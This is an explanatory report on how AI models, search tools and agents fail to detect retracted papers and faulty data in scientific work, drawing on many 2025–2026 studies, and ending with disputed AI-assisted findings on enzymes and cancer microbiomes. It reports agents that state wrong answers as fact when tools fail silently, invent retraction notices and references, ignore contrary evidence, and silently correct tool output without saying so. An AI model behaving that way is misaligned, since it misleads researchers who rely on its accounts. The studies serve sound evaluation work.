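In April 2026, Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three models that could not search the web. They saw the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and had to state whether each had been retracted. All the articles had attracted heavy attention online, and journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models therefore had an unusually good chance of knowing the answer, but they missed most of the retractions:

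| Model | Retractions recognized, out of 161 |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) |

The models often justified a wrong answer by saying that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction. They may have searched the text they were given instead of using what they had learned in training. When they did recognize a retraction, they usually got the details wrong. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper partly to data fabrication, but the journal's notice stated that the paper had misrepresented its materials, measurements and data processing.

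The models also tended to miss the same articles. All three missed 125 of the 161, so asking a second or third model would have added little.

False alarms were rare. Thelwall gave the models 34,070 articles that had not been retracted, and they wrongly reported a retraction in 28 of about 48,800 usable answers based on titles and abstracts. With the full text, they did so in 55 usable answers (0.11%). Some false alarms came with detailed but invented retraction notices, one of which included a journal name, a charge of plagiarism and a list of the papers supposedly copied.

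Even so few false alarms can outnumber the correct warnings, because retractions are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 papers are retracted. At the three models' average detection rate of 15%, a model would flag 15 of them and miss 85. At the false-alarm rate for titles and abstracts, it would also flag about 57 valid papers, so only about one warning in five would be correct.

Another experiment, described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, produced far more false alarms. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, the German researcher with the most retractions, 50 were papers of his that journals had not retracted, and the rest were by other researchers named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged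 almost 18% of Boldt's other papers, but only about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes.

The chatbots may have associated Boldt's work with retraction without knowing which papers it affected. Their answers also changed over time. Three months later, some replied that certain papers were "worth double-checking" instead of giving a clear verdict.

### How models judge a retracted paper

People who ask an AI tool about a paper rarely ask whether a journal has retracted it. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether a model would raise the problem without being asked about it. In September 2024 they gave GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI has since superseded, the titles and abstracts of 217 well-known articles and asked it to rate each article's quality 30 times, using the criteria of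 Britain's national research assessment.

None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error. On average, 73% of the articles scored between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). Some of the articles had only a correction or an expression of concern, and journals had replaced others with new versions instead of fully retracting them. The model's training cutoff explains few of the omissions, because only eight of the articles first faced serious criticism after it.

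The team had also mistakenly included two entries in which a retraction notice had replaced the abstract. These scored only 1.01 and 1.13 stars. The model may have scored them low because of the retractions, although a notice contains no research to rate and might have scored badly anyway.

The team then took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers described the claim as true, partly true or consistent with research, and only 1% called it false. Some of the positive answers may be right, since other studies may support a retracted claim. But the model also affirmed the false claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* was the earliest known species of cheetah. The only fossil of this "species" was a forgery, and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012. The model's answers were more cautious on some health topics, and they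 consistently expressed doubt about three claims about COVID-19.

AI models can miss a retraction even when given the entire paper. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, uploaded a retracted paper to several AI tools and asked for summaries. *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* reports that OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM gave no warning, even when the word "RETRACTED" was stamped across the pages. In Thelwall's 2026 test, by contrast, the models had to state whether each article was retracted. Three articles with "RETRACTED" at the start of their titles were mistakenly included among the valid ones, and the models recognized them as retracted in eight of nine answers based on the full text. Models thus seem much more likely to report a retraction when asked about it, or when the notice is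 in the title rather than in a stamp that software may fail to read.

### Which papers search tools cite

Search tools could avoid the limits of a model's training by looking up each paper's current status. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review tested four tools marketed for research with questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. None of the tools mentioned the retractions:

| Tool | Retracted papers cited, out of 21 | What the company told the magazine |
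|---|---|---|
| Elicit | 5 | It removed papers that OpenAlex flagged and was adding other sources |
| Perplexity | 11 | It did not claim to be completely accurate |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 17 | It did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers |
| Consensus | 18 | It had recently added better retraction data |

In August, after Consensus added data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, it cited only five of the same retracted papers. The improvement suggests that missing data caused much of the problem.

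Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They chose the ten most-cited retracted papers and five that journals had retracted very recently. For each paper, they asked the tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They then asked whether it was retracted, and why. A tool handled a paper correctly only if all five answers were right:

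| Tool | Papers handled correctly, out of 15 | Papers included in overviews or lists without a warning | Answers whose rating changed on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 7% |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 3% |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 16% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 11% |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 9% |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 11% |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 25% |

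The three tools designed for research did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of them search fixed databases that are slow to pick up retractions, but their test could not confirm this. OpenEvidence, a medical tool that they analyzed separately, handled two of 13 papers correctly, according to an earlier abstract of the study.

The scoring was strict in counting an answer as wrong if it called a paper "heavily criticized" instead of retracted. But in the overviews, a tool got credit for leaving out a retracted paper even if it had simply failed to find it. Fifteen papers are also too few to rank the tools reliably. ChatGPT 5 succeeded on eight of them, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 75%.

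*AI misuse of retracted literature* shows why a low number of retracted citations can be misleading. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took conclusions from 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked three chatbots which study had reached each one. The ideal answer would name the paper and warn that it was retracted. ChatGPT-4o used retracted papers in 74 answers and warned of the retraction in just over 60% of those. Grok 3 used them in 69 answers and gave a warning in 46%. DeepSeek-V3 used a retracted paper in only one answer, but it invented references in 82. None of the chatbots wrongly described any of 20 valid papers as retracted.

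The stem-cell papers may have been easier than most for a search tool to recognize as retracted, because the team found them by searching PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction".

Published accounts conflict on the results of an earlier test by some of the same researchers. According to MIT Technology Review, ChatGPT's answers referred to retracted papers in five of 21 cases and advised caution in three. Labenbacher and colleagues report that in the same experiment, more than 70% of prompts produced answers based on retracted studies without a warning. The two figures cannot both be right, so either one needs checking against the original paper before use.

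### Tools that found the retractions

Some tools do warn users. Tay compared tools on two papers from 2020. One was a widely criticized study of scientific mentoring, whose retraction many articles discussed. The other had a quiet retraction in 2021, which received one post on Retraction Watch and a brief comment elsewhere, but no mention in other journal articles. The tools included the "deep research" modes of OpenAI and Gemini, which search the web and write a report:

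| Tool | Famous retraction | Quiet retraction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Gemini deep research | Warned | Warned |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | Warned | No warning |
| Undermind | No warning | Warned |
| Elicit | Warned | Did not find the paper |
| Primo Research Assistant | No warning | No warning |

The differences help show where a tool's retraction warnings come from. OpenAI and Gemini found the Retraction Watch post about the quiet paper. Ai2 ScholarQA seems to have relied on discussion of the famous paper in other papers, and no papers discussed the quiet one. Undermind's records had "RETRACTED" in the title of the quiet paper but not the famous one.

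Scite's search page correctly labeled the famous paper as retracted, but its AI assistant summarized the paper without mentioning the retraction. Scopus AI avoided the problem by leaving the paper out of its results. This exclusion protects users who want reliable findings, but it would hinder an AI agent studying fraud or checking whether earlier work depended on the paper.

AI tools can also miss a retraction because they store old copies of papers. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* reports that SciSpace had apparently kept an old version of a retracted paper. When the librarians asked its chatbot whether the paper was retracted, it replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper." Consensus gave no warning either, but it linked to the publisher's page, where a reader would see the retraction notice. An agent that read only the summary would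 miss the notice.

### Newer models and longer tasks

These tests are already old by the standards of AI. The experiments with search tools date from 2025, and even the April 2026 test used models released the year before. Evidence from late 2026 is mostly anecdotal. *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, when asked two questions, recommended a paper on soy labels and taste retracted in 2017 and a paper on the immune system retracted in 2024 for falsified data. It gave no warning about the soy paper and called the immune-system paper the "one authoritative citation" to use. McIntosh and Agrawal do not name the model version, and two examples cannot show how often this happens.

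The tests mostly examine single answers or short conversations, in which a user can still click a link and see the retraction notice. An AI scientist might retrieve dozens of papers, extract numbers from them and run an analysis before anyone reads the result. If it left out a retraction warning at the first step, it could base the rest of its work on the retracted finding, much as human reviewers have included retracted trials in meta-analyses. But a longer task also gives the system more chances to check its sources, so its error rate could be higher or lower than in the chat tests.

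Chauhan argues that benchmarks for AI scientists should score awareness of retractions. If an automated judge rewards novel and confident proposals but ignores whether their sources have been retracted, the system has no incentive to check.

A fair test would also compare AI agents with people by counting the retracted references in papers that each wrote on the same topics. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, found that 2.1% of 10.5 million biomedical papers published between 2015 and 2023 cited a paper that was already retracted. This rate is far lower than the 17 or 18 out of 21 cited in the AI tests, but those tests used questions designed to lead to retracted papers.

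Checking for retractions would still miss bad papers that journals have not yet retracted. In Mohasel Arjomandi's data, 84% of the papers that journals later retracted cited no retracted work, so a clean reference list is little evidence that a paper is sound.

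## Experiments that give AI agents faulty data or hard databases

Tests with retracted papers rely on errors that journals have already announced, but researchers can also use fault injection, which means putting known errors into data or tool outputs to see whether a system detects them. According to *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), engineers have long tested computer systems this way, and some companies cause controlled failures in live services to find weaknesses before customers do. Researchers who plant the errors can count how many an agent misses without first having to work out which records are wrong, as an auditor of a real database must. Other experiments leave the records unchanged and test whether agents can retrieve the right ones from a database.

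### Damaged files and decoys

Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *BioAgent Bench*, gave agents ten common bioinformatics tasks, such as finding the mutation that causes cystic fibrosis in one family and identifying viruses in a sick dolphin's feces. With sound data, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 completed 92.5% of the required steps. The team then damaged some of the input files in each task. The agent noticed the damage in seven of the ten:

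| Damage | Tasks | Noticed |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% of the letters in the sequencing data replaced with N, for "unknown" | 6 | 6 |
| Every count in a table of gene activity set to 777 | 1 | 1 |
| A results table filled with constant, uninformative values | 1 | 0 |
| 1,600 extra A's inserted at random places in genome files | 1 | 0 |
| Descriptions of the samples scrambled | 1 | 0 |

The agent caught the most drastic damage and missed three faults that left files looking roughly normal. The detection rate of 70% therefore depends heavily on which faults the team chose. The team also ran each test only once, so even for this mix of faults the true rate could plausibly be from 35% to 93%.

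When the agent missed a fault, it carried on as if the data were valid. In the cystic fibrosis task, the scrambled descriptions contradicted the agent's instructions, but it finished the analysis and reported an incorrect result. The agent sometimes continued even after noticing a fault. In three tasks, it flagged the damage, then tried to work around it with other analyses or downloaded reference data. In another, it continued until a program failed.

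The team also added decoy files, which the agent wrongly used in two of the ten tasks. In one, it was comparing *Micrococcus* genomes and loaded every file with a certain ending, including an *E. coli* genome. In the other, it needed to identify bacteria but picked a database of viruses.

### Wrong numbers from a calculator and a database

*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) compares errors that a model can check by its own reasoning with errors that it cannot. First, eight models solved school arithmetic problems with a calculator that gave a wrong answer 15% of the time, often off by only one or two. The researchers did not tell the models that the calculator might be wrong.

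Five models also answered 280 chemistry questions, using the same calculator and a database of 57 records on 22 molecules. Each database lookup had a 15% chance of returning a wrong value. It could be the value for a similar molecule, the value for the right molecule under different conditions, or the right value changed by 0.5% to 3%. The five models that did both tasks responded as follows:

| Source of the wrong value | Model used it | Model repeated the faulty call |
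|---|---|---|
| Calculator, in arithmetic | 184 of 1,702 (11%) | 774 of 1,835 (42%) |
| Calculator, in chemistry | 164 of 260 (63%) | 0 of 278 |
| Chemistry database | 681 of 702 (97%) | 2 of 718 (0.3%) |

The middle column leaves out cases in which the record of the run did not show which value the model used.

In arithmetic, the models often corrected the calculator without mentioning it. If it returned 29 instead of 30, a model might continue with 30. A model can do this because it can roughly predict the answer. It can't do the same for a molecular energy of −46.2465 electronvolts, so a number 1% away looks just as plausible. An error of 1% in that energy is about 0.46 electronvolts, enough to reverse the order of two molecules whose energies differ by 0.3. When the first lookup in a chemistry problem was faulty, the models were right only 2% to 4% of the time, compared with 75% to 86%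 when it was sound.

Repeating a lookup would usually have exposed the fault, because each call had a separate 15% chance of going wrong. A real database would return the same wrong entry every time. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) similarly argues that extra tool calls do not show that a data-analysis agent has checked its work properly, since it may be consulting the same unreliable source again.

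The calculator's errors were mostly 5% shifts in chemistry but small whole numbers in arithmetic, so the comparison is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The five models tested on chemistry were also much weaker than the strongest models available in October 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, which was tested only on arithmetic, used the wrong value in 43 of 460 cases.

### Errors that come without a warning

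Agents handle a fault much better when the tool reports an error. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, planted faults in files, databases and web services during 2,100 runs of four agents. When the computer denied access to a file, in 78% of runs the agents admitted they had no answer, and in 15% they stated a wrong answer as fact. When a tool returned incomplete or altered data with no error message, they stated a wrong answer in 38% of runs. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half the rows. DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest rate of false answers overall, but it still gave them in 27% of runs where the data was incomplete or altered without an error message.

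Kraishan found a similar difference in a test of six models. They treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which nobody had planted a fault. If such reports are just as common when there is a hidden fault, the models really noticed only about 44% of the plausible wrong values:

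(0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) ≈ 0.44

An extra instruction to check every result made no measurable difference.

Most errors in scientific databases cause no visible failure. A request for a wrongly labeled protein, for example, succeeds and returns a record in the usual format. Kaynar and colleagues reduced false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs by adding a second model and some code to monitor the agent. One of the code's main checks was whether the numbers in an answer appeared in the tools' output. This check catches invented numbers but would miss a wrong number copied from a database.

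Software designed to find bad data also has trouble detecting errors that produce plausible values. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes a test on materials data in which 15% of the records contained planted errors. A combination of checks caught 81% of the errors, and most of those it missed had plausible values. A check for values outside the normal range caught only 38% of the unit errors.

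### Weak protein labels taken at face value

Evidence can also mislead an agent when no one has planted a fault in it. *Benchmarking Agentic Large Language Models for Complex Protein-Set Functional Annotation*, a 2026 preprint, describes a test with 1,705 proteins in 73 groups of related sequences. The agents judged how relevant each group was to calcification, the process by which organisms build hard mineral structures such as shells. For each group, they received its closest matches in Swiss-Prot, its domains, and predictions of whether its proteins sit in a membrane or leave the cell.

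The preprint reports that the agents often took the names of weak Swiss-Prot matches at face value. Some proteins contain low-complexity stretches, which repeat a few amino acids. Two such stretches can look alike because they use the same few amino acids, even if the proteins are unrelated. The name of the matching protein may therefore be correct in Swiss-Prot but wrong for the new protein. Automatic annotation transfer can make the same mistake, but here a language model makes it while weighing several kinds of evidence.

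The agents also overrated some proteins that contained a particular repeated motif. They thought some ordinary enzymes helped build the mineral structure when those enzymes showed only weak signs of leaving the cell.

The researchers ran three setups, two with Claude Opus 4.7 and one with GPT-5.4, three times each on identical files and instructions. All nine runs covered every group, but two runs of the same setup gave the same relevance rating to only 34% to 74% of the groups. The number of groups rated highly relevant ranged from 0 to 12, so a laboratory relying on a single run could have pursued a dozen candidates or none. After reviewing the evidence, the research team settled on three. That list is a judgement, since nobody tested the proteins in a laboratory, but the disagreement between runs does not depend on it.

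### Viral sequences the agents failed to find

An agent can also reach a wrong conclusion from accurate records if it retrieves the wrong ones. *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026), an article Anthropic published in June, describes a test of this called VirBench. The full study is *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (Nasri, Gurev and colleagues, 2026). VirBench consists of 120 requests for sequences from NCBI Virus, a website that collects viral records from GenBank and other databases. The requests cover 40 pathogens and typically combine about six conditions, such as host, country, date and sequence length. The team established the correct number of sequences for each request by searching the website by hand.

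Six agents tried each request three times. Their mean accuracy ranged from 16.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, to 91.3% for GPT-5.5. The database's programming interface delivers long downloads in batches of up to 1,000 records, and agents retrieved too few sequences when they stopped before the last batch. They retrieved too many when they applied a condition incorrectly.

Some records were hard to find because the information was in an unexpected place. One request was for influenza sequences from Korea. Three sequences met all the conditions, but their location field was empty and their region field contained only "Asia". The country appeared in the name of the virus, as in "A/Korea/426/1968(H2N2)". A person using the website would find these records because it searches the name as well as the location fields, but an agent that filtered by the location field alone would conclude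 that there were none.

The same problem can arise with other databases. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of database tools for agents, found that searches of the structural biology database EMDB return at most 1,000 rows, even when more match. Agents using its programming interface also lack many of the website's filters. *LABBench2* (2026), a broader test of AI systems on biology tasks, names reliable use of scientific databases as a key missing ability.

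### From missing sequences to a wrong date

One VirBench request, about the West African Ebola epidemic, was for nearly complete virus sequences from people in Africa, collected between 1 January and 20 June 2014, excluding samples grown in a laboratory. The correct total was 266 sequences. Claude Sonnet 4 was given the same request three times and returned 106 sequences, then 15, then 5.

The team then used each set to estimate when the outbreak began. Viruses accumulate mutations at a roughly steady rate, so software can arrange the sequences in a family tree and estimate the date of their most recent common ancestor. The manually retrieved set gave a date in January 2014, consistent with earlier research. The set of 106 gave April 2014, and one of the two smaller sets gave 1922.

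The set of 106 contained no sequences from Guinea, where the epidemic started. Removing branches from a family tree can make the common ancestor of the remaining viruses more recent, but never older, so the missing Guinean sequences could explain the later date but not the 1922 one. Luebbert does not explain the 1922 date, but a handful of sequences may be too few to estimate the mutation rate, or the set may have included some that did not belong.

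The April date is the more dangerous error because it looks reasonable, as does the set of 106 sequences, whereas anyone who knew about the epidemic would reject 1922. April falls outside the 95% range that Luebbert cites for the ancestor's date, 27 January to 14 March. An investigator who relied on the agent would underestimate how long the virus had been spreading by about three months.

The same unreliable retrieval affected a question about treatment. The team looked for known mutations in the parts of the virus that two antibody drugs attach to. Sonnet 4's first set of sequences gave a nearly correct result. The result from the second set left out most of the mutated positions, and the result from the third highlighted different positions.

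### A fixed retrieval tool

Nasri and colleagues also built gget virus, a program that runs these searches by a fixed procedure. An agent gives it the conditions, and the program selects which of NCBI's interfaces to use, collects every batch, and retries failed requests. It first downloads only short descriptions of the records, filters them by as many of the conditions as it can, and then downloads the full sequences for the records that remain. When it filters by location, it also looks for the location in the virus's name, as the website does.

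The team repeated the test after telling the agents to use the program:

| Agent | Accuracy without gget virus | Accuracy with gget virus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| Biomni (running Claude Sonnet 4) | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

If a project needed ten such searches and their errors were independent, GPT-5.5, the best agent, would get all ten right about 40% of the time without the program and 97% of the time with it. Without the program, GPT-5.5 also returned almost the same number of sequences each time it repeated a request, so running a search again would rarely have revealed a mistake.

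Most of the remaining errors came from how the agents used the program. Some agents filtered correct results again and removed valid sequences, or read only part of a large file. In 25 of its 360 runs, GPT-5.2-pro did not follow the instruction to use gget virus.

Nasri and colleagues designed both the test and the program, gget virus, which imitates the website that supplied the correct answers. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with the website. If a record lists the wrong country, the website and gget virus will both put it in the wrong set, and Nasri and colleagues acknowledge that the program cannot correct such errors.

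### Evidence that contradicts what a model believes

Even with the right data, an agent may not revise its beliefs. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in eight areas of science, with tasks such as identifying the substances dissolved in a liquid. The researchers analyzed the steps of 619 runs, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* In 68% of the runs, the agent obtained at least one result and then ignored it. It stated a hypothesis without testing it in 53% of the runs, and revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%.

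The 26% is a share of all runs, some of which may never have produced contrary evidence. The result also relied heavily on the judgement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which classified the steps and was one of the three models tested. The other two were GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, and all three are now well behind the leading models.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells, using altered versions of the data. In one version, they removed the evidence for the correct answer, so an agent that relied on the data should change its answer or report a problem. In another, they changed the data to support a different answer, which such an agent should choose.

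The three Claude models answered 95% of the original questions correctly, but they also answered 83% correctly with no data. They gave the correct answer at first and then responded properly to both changes in only 41% of cases. In one run, the agent had to say which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels, but Zhang and Li had deleted the right answer, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noted that the gene was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

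When the data supported a different answer, the Claude models switched to it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Prior knowledge seems to be a major reason they kept the original. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in the ten questions about specific genes, the share of runs that followed the changed data rose from 58% to 93%.

Keeping the original answer can be reasonable, since a dataset that contradicts well-established biology may be wrong. But most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. The multiple-choice format also pushed agents to answer when the evidence was missing. Adding an "insufficient data" option cut the credit that Claude agents received for the original answer by more than half.

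The same habit was useful in the calculator experiment, where the models rejected wrong results when they already knew roughly what to expect. The two studies suggest that an agent is more likely to accept a database error about an obscure protein or molecule than one about a familiar subject. An agent that trusts its memory may also dismiss a genuine discovery as an error.

### Planted faults and real errors

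Many planted faults are cruder than the mistakes curators make. It is easy to recognize a damaged file when 90% of its DNA letters are unknown, but much harder to spot a protein that belongs to the right superfamily and has the name of the wrong enzyme. Sometimes only a laboratory experiment can show whether the name is correct. An agent that caught every damaged file in BioAgent Bench could still accept thousands of wrong enzyme names. Fa and colleagues acknowledge that the most realistic faults, in which the files are valid but the biology is implausible, are also the most relevant to safety.

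*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested agents on eight real neuroscience datasets. Most of the agents' errors involved scientific interpretation, such as which trials to include or what an ambiguous variable meant. Many of these errors seemed reasonable and were hard to detect without careful inspection.

The experiments also cannot show how often agents go wrong in practice. Adeniji and colleagues made 15% of tool calls faulty, but the error rate in a real database might be far lower or, in some enzyme families, far higher. None of the main experiments tested people on the same faults under the same conditions. Fa and colleagues expect a human analyst would have spotted the faults their agent missed, but they did not test this.

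Results also become outdated quickly. Claude Sonnet 4 handled about one in six VirBench requests correctly, while GPT-5.5, released about a year later, handled more than nine in ten correctly. Luebbert expects that models may soon manage without tools like gget virus, but argues that a fixed tool would still be cheaper, faster and easier to audit.

However, better models will not necessarily rely more on the data they receive. In Zhang and Li's experiment, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 responded properly to both changes in 56% of cases, compared with 35% for the much stronger Opus 5.5. Haiku's lead came partly from cases where it changed its answer without explaining that the evidence was missing. When Zhang and Li also required that explanation, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

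## Three AI-assisted findings disputed over their source data

Outside fault-injection experiments, a bad record may come to light only years after a journal publishes a result that relies on it. Critics have raised this problem in disputes over the functions of bacterial enzymes, microbes in tumors, and new inorganic materials. All three projects used machine learning, but only the materials project had a system that ran its own experiments, and none used a present-day language-model agent. The cases show that faulty or misread source data can mislead AI-assisted research, but they don't show how often this happens.

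### Predicted functions for 464 proteins

*E. coli* is one of the best-studied organisms, yet about 30% of its genes remain incompletely characterized. In *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) tried to fill some of the gaps with DeepECtransformer, a neural network that predicts an enzyme's EC number from its sequence. The first digits of an EC number give the general type of reaction, and the last usually specifies the molecule the enzyme acts on. The network predicted EC numbers for 464 of 1,569 poorly understood *E. coli* proteins. The team tested three of the 464 in the laboratory, and all three showed the predicted activity.

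The network had learned from 22 million sequences in UniProt's April 2018 release, at most about 1% of them from the reviewed section. The team measured its accuracy on a random tenth of the same data, which they had set aside. This test could not expose a wrong label that software had copied to many similar proteins, because the label would appear in both the training and test data. However, the network did correct some of UniProt's mistakes. For example, it reclassified an algal protein from lactate dehydrogenase to malate dehydrogenase, and a laboratory test confirmed the change.

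Two years later, de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, checked 453 of the *E. coli* predictions by hand against databases and published papers:

| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already listed the function | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than UniProt's label | 27 |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 |
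| Uncertain | 42 |
| Published evidence contradicts the prediction | 119 |
| Implausible repetition of the same EC number | 126 |

An earlier preprint reported slightly different totals of 135 predictions already in UniProt and 148 suspicious repetitions. Thomas (2025) cites these figures in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*, an essay on the dispute.

For 121 of the 136 predictions in the first row, UniProt listed the same EC number in August 2024. In 87% of those cases, the number was already in the UniProt version used for training, so the network may have repeated what it had learned. Kim and colleagues had chosen proteins that lacked experimental evidence, whether or not they had a label, and presented only 295 complete EC numbers as unique to their network. The critics treated agreement with UniProt as correct, so they would have missed any mistake that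 the network and UniProt shared.

The repetitions are harder to defend. The network labeled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, enzymes that help bacteria sense their surroundings. None of the 12 resembles a known histidine kinase, and experiments support other functions for eight of them. The critics suggest that when the network could not distinguish between functions, it defaulted to labels common in its training data. Kim and colleagues' own results fit this explanation, since the network was more accurate for EC numbers with more training examples.

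Other predictions conflicted with basic facts about the bacterium. For instance, the network labeled the protein YjhQ as an enzyme that makes mycothiol, which *E. coli* does not produce.

### YciO and TsaC

YciO was one of the three proteins that passed a laboratory test. The network predicted that it did the same job as TsaC, an enzyme that carries out the first step in a chemical modification of transfer RNA. According to Thomas, de Crécy-Lagard had studied YciO more than a decade earlier and recognized the mistake. Her experiments had shown that *E. coli* cannot live without TsaC, even when the cell makes extra YciO. If YciO did the same job, it should have been able to replace TsaC.

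The laboratory test was not necessarily wrong, but its meaning depended on the comparison. Kim and colleagues compared YciO with published values for an enzyme from another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, and YciO appeared to be several times more active. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues compared it with *E. coli*'s own TsaC at the same enzyme concentration and under similar conditions. YciO made 0.14 nanomolar of product per minute, and TsaC made 2.8 micromolar, or 2,800 nanomolar:

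2,800 / 0.14 = 20,000

An activity 20,000 times weaker may be left over from an earlier function. YciO and TsaC probably descend from a single gene that was duplicated. After a duplication, one copy can take on a new function and still keep a trace of the old one. A test tube experiment may detect that trace even if it does not matter in the cell.

The training data may also have contributed to the mistake. Kim and colleagues report that the training sequence most similar to YciO already had the label that the network predicted. If that sequence was another YciO-type protein, its label was probably wrong and the network copied the error. If it was a true relative of TsaC, the label was right but did not apply to YciO. The paper does not give enough information to tell which of these happened.

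Kim and colleagues argued that the network had recognized meaningful features, because the parts of YciO it focused on matched a standard pattern for the TsaC family. But YciO shares most of TsaC's active site, where the enzyme's reaction happens, so a match there cannot distinguish the two. Outside the active site, YciO has a large positively charged surface patch that TsaC lacks. In many species, the *yciO* gene is also next to one for an enzyme that trims ribosomal RNA. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues think YciO may act on ribosomal RNA, but its function is still unknown.

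Of the other two tested predictions, the critics accepted the one for YgfF, a glucose-processing enzyme, and called the one for YjdM uncertain. YjdM can break down the compound phosphonoacetate in a test tube, but in most other species its gene is not near the genes for that pathway.

The original paper also gives two different predicted EC numbers for YciO, 2.7.7.87 in one place and 3.1.11.2 in another. The second number belongs to a different class of enzymes, so an AI agent that extracted it would record a function that nobody had proposed.

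### Human DNA counted as bacteria

The second dispute began with an attempt to diagnose cancer from microbes. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) searched for microbial DNA and RNA in 18,116 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, an American collection of sequence data from cancer patients. They reported that most major cancers had distinctive microbial signatures in tissue and blood. Most of their machine-learning models were 95% to 100% accurate. The New York Times (2023) reports that Rob Knight, who led the study, co-founded the company Micronoma in 2019 to develop cancer tests based on the findings.

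Other scientists became suspicious because some of the microbes made no sense in people. The models relied on species from plants, oceans and extreme environments. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, downloaded 1,255 of the original samples, covering three cancers, and traced the problem to a combination of three faults:

1. Poore and colleagues had removed the reads (short stretches of sequence) that matched a human reference genome, but that reference was incomplete. On average, between 1.4 million and 3.3 million human reads per sample remained, depending on the cancer.
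2. They compared the remaining reads with a database of about 60,000 microbial genomes. Some of these were unfinished drafts that contained human DNA under a bacterium's name, a form of contamination that an audit had described in 2019.
3. The database did not include the human genome. A leftover human read therefore had no correct match available, and the software could assign it to a contaminated bacterial genome.

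To show the effect, Gihawi and colleagues reanalyzed one bladder tumor with several databases. They looked at two groups of bacteria, *Streptococcus* and *Waddlia*:

| Analysis of the same tumor | *Streptococcus* | *Waddlia* |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 327,985 | 20,673 |
| Bacterial genomes including drafts, without the human genome | 1,434,287 | 197,811 |
| The same bacterial genomes, with the human genome added | 10,792 | 174 |
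| Finished microbial genomes and the human genome | 1 | 0 |

The second row shows how easily false matches arise, though it does not reproduce the original counts exactly, since the databases differed. When the team compared those matches with a complete human genome, more than 98% were human. Adding the human genome to the database removed most of the false matches, and leaving out draft genomes removed nearly all the rest.

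The tumor was typical. The original study had reported an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads in the bladder cancer samples, and the new analysis found 36.

### Cancer signatures in empty data

Gihawi and colleagues also found an error in the normalization, a step that adjusts the counts to remove technical differences between groups of samples, such as those from different sequencing centers. Falsely detected bacteria alone would not explain why the models could tell cancers apart so well.

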